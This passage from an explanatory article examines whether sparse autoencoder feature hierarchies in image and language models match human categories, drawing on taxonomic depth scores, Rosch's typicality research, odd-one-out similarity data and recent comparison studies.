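| Duck, owl, penguin, robin | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Mallard, pintail, teal, mushroom | 6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The four birds belong to different orders, so the smallest group that contains any two of them is the class of birds. The three ducks belong to one genus, but the only group that contains both them and the mushroom is all living things. Both features average 3, although the first is a good bird feature and the second isn't a sensible category. The average measures how closely related the species are overall, but it doesn't identify a group.

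These are the published averages for each level of the SAE:

| Level of the SAE | Rank that set its size | Average depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kingdoms | 3.33 |
| 1 | Phyla | 2.92 |
| 2 | Classes | 3.85 |
| 3 | Orders | 3.86 |
| 4 | Families | 4.06 |

Pach and colleagues say depth correlates with level, which suggests to them that the SAE's hierarchy "can be aligned with human-defined hierarchy". Across these five averages the correlation is about 0.81. The increase isn't steady, but the top level has only three features, so the drop from 3.33 to 2.92 may be due to chance.

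The range of average depths is also narrow. Photographs from across the animal kingdom would have an average depth of perhaps 1 to 2, yet the two broadest levels average 3.33 and 2.92. Four birds from different orders would average about the same, at 3. Using only the 16 strongest images probably makes broad features look narrower than they are.

This test avoids the main circularity because it needs no label, explainer or judge. People classified the species, and the photographs were selected using the network's activations. The taxonomy determined the size of each level, but not which species the SAE grouped together.

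The test does not evaluate individual links between features, because a Matryoshka SAE does not assign parents to features. If someone drew links between the levels and put a beetle feature under a bird feature, every number in the table would stay the same. Finer features would probably get higher scores even if the branches were wrong, since photographs that look alike often show related species. The increase with level is therefore evidence that later features tend to be narrower, but not that they are narrower versions of particular earlier features.

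Researchers could use the same data to test the links between parent and child features. They could find the smallest biological group that contains most of each feature's top images, then check whether the child's group lies inside the parent's. A link that placed a beetle feature under a bird feature would fail because beetles are not birds. A test like this could catch the sort of error that Cao and colleagues found, in which a political feature had perfect activation coverage under a "time" feature.

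### Expert taxonomies and everyday categories

A feature tree could pass that test and still not follow everyday categories, because biologists classify species by descent and most people don't. An oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine, but people call the oak and the pine trees and leave the strawberry out. A feature for trees would respond to species from different classes and get a low depth score, although nearly everyone has the category "tree".

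WordNet is closer to ordinary language because it arranges the meanings of words, but its upper levels are partly scientific. It places dogs under canines, then carnivores, then placental mammals, though few people would describe a dog as a kind of placental mammal.

ImageNet's top-level categories are also very uneven in size. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a 2025 study of how image networks organise what they learn, reports that the hierarchy has seven classes at its highest level and that two of them, artifacts and animals, contain 95% of the images. An SAE that only separated animals from artifacts would match the top of this hierarchy on nearly every image, so a fair score would have to give credit for finer distinctions.

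WordNet is free to download and widely copied, so it may well be in language models' training text. A feature tree that matched WordNet would still match its compilers' categories, but it might reflect a memorised reference work more than the way people ordinarily use words.

Some methods start from a human-made taxonomy. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) builds its dictionary of features from a concept hierarchy such as WordNet. This can be useful for classifying images, but the resulting hierarchy isn't evidence that the network learned human categories on its own.

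### What psychologists measure

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people prefer to use categories at a middle level of detail, which the researchers called the basic level. Someone who sees a poodle will usually call it a dog, not an animal or a poodle. A taxonomy contains all three levels but doesn't mark one as preferred.

Rosch also studied typicality, which is how good an example of a category something is. People rate a robin as a very typical bird and a penguin as a poor example, even though they know both are birds. Suppose a feature tree has a parent for birds, with children for robins, sparrows and penguins. Every link agrees with the biological classification, and people would accept them all. But the tree places the penguin as close to "bird" as the robin, so it doesn't represent the difference in typicality that people notice at once.

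Whether this counts against the tree depends on what "follows human categories" requires. The tree passes if people only have to accept the members of each branch, but it may do badly if it has to predict which things people treat as similar.

Odd-one-out choices measure how similar people judge objects to be. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), online workers saw photographs of three objects, without labels or captions, and chose the one least like the other two. They judged about 1.45 million sets of three, drawn from 1,854 objects. The public collection has since grown to 4.7 million choices.

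*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that the task has the advantage of not requiring people to use a rating scale in the same way. People still disagree, though, and the paper puts the highest accuracy any method could reach in predicting their choices at about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Researchers turn the choices into similarities with a simple model. If s(i, j) is the similarity of objects i and j, the chance that someone pairs them and rejects k is

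e^s(i, j) / (e^s(i, j) + e^s(i, k) + e^s(j, k))

In an invented example, the similarity is 1.5 between a robin and a penguin, 2.0 between the penguin and a seal, and 0.2 between the robin and the seal. The model predicts that 56% of people would pick the robin as the odd one out, 34% the seal and 9% the penguin. With these numbers, most people would pair the penguin with the seal because both swim in cold seas, whereas biological classification pairs it with the robin because both are birds.

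### Category membership and typicality in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic human data. The data come from two of Rosch's studies and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, and cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They are a little messier than a taxonomy. For example, one category of birds includes a bat, as a poor example. The ratings were not previously available in machine-readable form, so the models are less likely to have memorised them than to have memorised WordNet.

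To test category membership, Shani and colleagues grouped the items by the similarity of the models' internal representations of them. They compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. All the models did better than chance, averaging about 0.45 at their input layer and about 0.55 at their best layer. The 0.55 is slightly inflated because they chose each model's best layer using the same score.

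The typicality test ranked items by how close each one's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings. The correlations were weak, below 0.2 for most models. Among the reported examples, BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model, had the highest correlation, at 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best tended to do worse on typicality than the input layer.

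A model can broadly agree with people about which things are birds but disagree about which birds are typical. The typicality result depends on one way of reading the representations, and a different measure might find more agreement. On category membership, Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that learn from little more than which words occur near each other, scored about as well as modern models. A feature tree that separates birds from furniture may therefore have picked up only the fact that people write about the two in different contexts.

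Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the comparison with SAE features in August 2026. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and listed the features active on it. The similarity of two words was

shared active features ÷ all features active on either word

If "robin" activates 50 features, "bird" activates 60 and they share 20, the similarity is 20/90, or about 0.22.

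The SAE features matched human categories no better than the model's ordinary activations did, and in many settings their best score was lower than the best score from the input embeddings. Correlations with human typicality ratings were around zero in most categories. The SAE similarities followed the model's own similarities more closely than they followed people's. These results suggest that features can have readable labels without together organising things in a human way.

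The main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 270M. The measure also gives every active feature equal weight, whether it represents birds or short words and however strongly it activates. If a "bird" feature responded more strongly to robins than to penguins, the measure would not reflect the difference.

Bolik and colleagues also tested how adding an adjective to a noun changes the features active on the noun. They found a substantial mismatch between the change in active features and the small change in meaning. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the "shovel" features to stay active and some "yellow" features to join them. Because of this mismatch, an object's position in a feature tree could depend on the adjective in front of it.

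### Using human choices to test a feature tree

Shani and colleagues studied typicality using ordinary activations, and Bolik and colleagues used an unstructured set of SAE features, so neither study tested a tree. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compares people's odd-one-out choices with image networks, and *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares them with language models. None of these papers compares the choices with an SAE feature tree, and there may be no published study that does.

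One way to compare a feature tree with people's categories is to use lowest common ancestors. Each object would go under the most specific feature that is reliably active on its photographs. For any three objects, the tree would then predict that people pair the two with the deepest common ancestor. Two trees could both have perfect links and still predict different pairs. Given a robin, a penguin and a seal, a tree with a branch for birds would pair the robin with the penguin, while a tree with a branch for sea animals would pair the penguin with the seal.

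Grandien and colleagues already calculate something similar. They correlate the similarity of two features with the depth of their common ancestor, and get 0.25 for the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels and 0.08 for the H-SAE. Their similarities come from an image network. If researchers matched the features to objects and used similarities from people's choices instead, they could compare the trees directly with human categories.

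Shallow trees would make few predictions. If a tree simply sorted objects into 27 equal groups, exactly two of three random objects would share a group only

3 × (1/27) × (26/27) ≈ 11%

of the time. In the other cases the tree would have no preference. Even so, 11% of 4.7 million choices is about 500,000, which is plenty. Researchers could compare the tree's accuracy on these with that of a shuffled tree. As a simpler check, they could use the 27 broad categories into which human raters sorted many of the same objects, according to *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025).

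These data cover things people can photograph, so they suit SAEs trained on image networks. They wouldn't help with the "time" tree, which includes concepts like "tonight" that people can't photograph. For that tree, researchers would have to collect new choices using words, for instance by asking people which of "day", "week" and "tonight" is the odd one out.
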